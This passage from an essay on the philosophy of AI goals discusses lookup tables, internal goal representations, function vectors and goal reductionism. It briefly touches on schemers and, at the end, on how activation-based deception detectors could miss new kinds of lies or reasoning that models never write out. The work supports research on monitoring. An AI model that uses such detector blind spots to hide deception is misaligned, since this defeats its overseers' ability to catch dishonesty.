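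No real network could be a complete table of this kind. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many for four million weights to store a separate move for each. Language has even more possible inputs. GPT-3, an early large language model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are more possible 18-token prompts than atoms in the observable universe. A network that does well on new inputs must compute its answers in some more general way. It could still use many heuristics, and Smith and colleagues note that a system could be partly a lookup table.

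Small lookup tables are practical, though, and they show how hidden structure can matter. Suppose a robot and its charger can each be on any of ten squares in a corridor, but never on the same one. A table with 90 entries is enough to send the robot the right way every time, and "it seeks the charger" then predicts everything the robot does in the corridor. Another robot might behave identically without a table, by comparing the two positions and moving towards the charger.

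If we change one entry in the table, the first robot will make a mistake in only one situation, whereas a fault in the other robot's comparison could send it the wrong way in dozens. If we add an eleventh square, the table has no entry for it, but the robot that compares positions may still work.

An interpretationist can use these differences too. Attributing the goal to the table-driven robot gives the wrong prediction in the longer corridor, so the robot doesn't count as having the goal if we consider enough situations. Only a complete table would pass every test, and nobody could build one for a system as complex as a language model. Block's machine is therefore a serious objection to the claim that only behaviour could ever matter, but it gives little reason to distrust well-tested attributions to real networks.

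### Goals as internal states

Representational realists accept the premise that a goal needs an internal part. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a form of this view in which a system has a belief or desire if it contains a state that carries information, has a definite content, can cause behaviour and plays the right role in the system. This view easily rules out goals in Block's machine, because the machine has no such states. It also explains why a goal might lead to different actions in different circumstances, since the same state would guide them all.

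Some systems store their goals in plain English. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with a written memory that the model consults before it acts. The best candidate for a desire in such an agent is a sentence in its memory beginning "You desire that". One agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a party, which explains why its many separate conversations all helped bring the party about. Anyone can rewrite the sentence and check whether the agent's plans change. Interpretationists and representational realists should therefore usually agree about these agents.

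In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes "thought logging" for networks without written goals. The log would list a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and then the goal of making that move.

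To produce such a log, researchers would have to identify more than the concepts active in the network. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. If it represents a war, it may believe that a war has begun or have the goal of starting one.

Chalmers identifies two common ways to work out what an internal state represents. One is to examine the information the state carries, as with probes, and the other is to examine how the network uses the state, as with interventions. Applied to desires, the second method means roughly that a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true.

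Such a log could be difficult to write for Leela's network, which often worked out a winning line while estimating only a modest chance of winning. The log would have to record whether the network judged that the line would win, and this is unclear both from the information in the network and from how the network used it.

Editing a supposed belief also gives mixed results. Researchers changed a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised visitors to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the edit changed more than one memorised sentence. But when a prompt began by asking about a tower in Rome, the model didn't name the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers concludes that the method hasn't revealed a robust representation of the fact. He also points out that researchers have mostly used the method to study beliefs and would have to extend it to goals.

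### Have researchers found anything that plays the role?

The premise that large networks contain no such parts is too strong for short-lived tasks. Friedman and Duede discuss function vectors. To find one, researchers give a language model a few examples of a task, such as pairs of words with opposite meanings. They average the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for the task and add the averages together. Inserting this vector into a run without examples can make the model perform the task.

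A function vector can change what a model is doing, so it comes closer to a goal than a represented location does. But it may only select a procedure, such as "give the opposite of the next word". Williams, whose work Friedman and Duede discuss, finds that function vectors and similar states have some but not all features of intentions. To make a stronger case for a goal, an experimenter would have to insert a function vector for an outcome that takes several steps to reach, then block the usual steps and see whether the model finds another way to reach it.

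A goal can also be scattered across a network. A computer may store one file in fragments all over a disk, but they still make up one file because the computer reassembles them when needed. The cheese channels in the maze network were scattered, but whether they work together across different mazes matters more than how many there are.

Researchers may also fail to find a goal because it never changes. To train a probe, they need examples in which the goal differs, and a network that always has the same goal provides none. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, a standing goal would be in the weights, so a search of the activations could miss it. This possibility makes a failed search weaker evidence that the network has no goal, but it is not evidence that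 the network has one.

Finding an internal state that seems to fit a goal doesn't establish that the network has that goal. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Friedman and Duede argue that a probe would have trouble telling such acceptance from belief, because both can guide what someone says and does. To distinguish them, we would have to change the stakes or the setting and see whether the attitude persists. A goal that a model adopts only while playing a role raises the same problem. Friedman and Duede conclude that research on a network's internals should start from careful study of its behaviour in many contexts.

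### Goals as loose descriptions

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject goal realism, their term for the idea that a network has a goal in some separate internal slot. They were arguing against the claim that training will probably produce schemers because a schemer could have many more possible goals than a harmless system could. That claim is more tempting if we imagine training as filling a slot with a goal drawn from a huge collection.

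According to the alternative view, goal reductionism, goals are loose descriptions of patterns in behaviour. Training examples show many patterns that we would describe as pursuing goals, and a network that learns them well will behave similarly. To predict a network's goals, we should therefore look at the behaviour that its training encouraged. Researchers can inspect training data more easily than they can find a hidden goal. Goal reductionism also explains why a language model might seem to have different goals in different contexts.

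Belrose and Pope acknowledge that training data may contain conflicting patterns and that their view doesn't predict which pattern a network will follow in unfamiliar situations. The main argument of their essay doesn't depend on this view. Belrose later called the section on goal realism "an argument in the alternative", for readers who still thought there was a valid way to treat the possible goals as equally likely.

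One critic replied that a network might develop something like a goal slot because a single general planner that can work towards many goals may need fewer weights than separate habits for each one. The evidence so far is mixed. The Sokoban network uses the same machinery to plan many different routes, but nobody has found a part of it that they could edit to change its objective. A language model's function vectors are more like the contents of a slot, although they may hold procedures rather than goals. Researchers can therefore test whether networks have goal slots by studying how they work, without first deciding what "goal" means.

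How a network came to behave as it does may make some goal attributions less likely, but it doesn't show that the network has no goals. People's desires also have causes that can be described without mentioning those desires. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments such as "a language model has no real goals because it only learned to predict text" and finds that they do not rule out beliefs and desires.

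### When the dispute is about words

Two people may agree on everything AlphaGo's policy network would do and on how its weights produce each move, yet disagree about whether it "really" wants to win. They would make the same predictions, so they disagree mostly about how to use the word "wants". Interpretationists and goal reductionists often differ only in this way. Both can explain a network's behaviour without assuming that some part of it stores a goal, but interpretationists call a goal attribution true if it predicts behaviour well enough, while reductionists call it loose.

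Chalmers has suggested the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" for cases where a system's behaviour meets the interpretationist's test, whether or not this amounts to a real belief or desire (Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). In Congdon's example, Claude seems to have a quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. We can use this attribution to predict more emails without deciding whether Claude has a mind.

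Whether an agent's states are called desires or quasi-desires may still matter for ethics. On some theories, a being's life goes better when it gets what it desires, and *AI Wellbeing* argues that certain language agents could have wellbeing on these grounds. Calling their states quasi-desires would leave open whether frustrating those states does any harm.

### When the dispute changes a prediction

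Suppose two networks plan deliveries, and both choose the fastest route in every test. One estimates the arrival time for each route and compares the times. The other has learned hundreds of separate rules, such as taking the motorway at night and the ring road in rush hour. "It wants to deliver quickly" predicts both networks' choices equally well on these routes. If the company adds a ferry, the description may still predict the first network's choices, but it is likely to fail for the second, which has no rule for when to take the ferry.

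The network that compares arrival times should take the ferry whenever that is faster, if it can estimate the crossing time. The network that relies on habits might ignore the ferry or treat it like a bridge. An interpretationist who watched it keep choosing slow routes would conclude that it didn't have such a general goal. Researchers who had examined its internals might have predicted those choices in advance.

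To make that prediction, they would need to find where the network compares arrival times and show that editing this comparison changed its choices across many kinds of route. That would give them a reason to expect the goal to carry over to the ferry, which a record of successful deliveries alone would not. If they found only separate habits, they should trust the goal attribution less in situations unlike those they had tested, but they could keep using it where it had already worked.

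Similar considerations apply to detecting deception. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, even though the program may find each one by a separate search and may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack. The pattern is real, but a probe trained on some examples might not detect others.

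If deception in language models worked like this, a detector that read their activations could pass its tests and then miss a new kind of lie. Current models usually write out their reasoning during complicated deception, which gives researchers something consistent to look for. Smith and colleagues warn that future models may be able to plan without writing anything down, and a detector's success will then depend on whether different deceptions share an internal mechanism.
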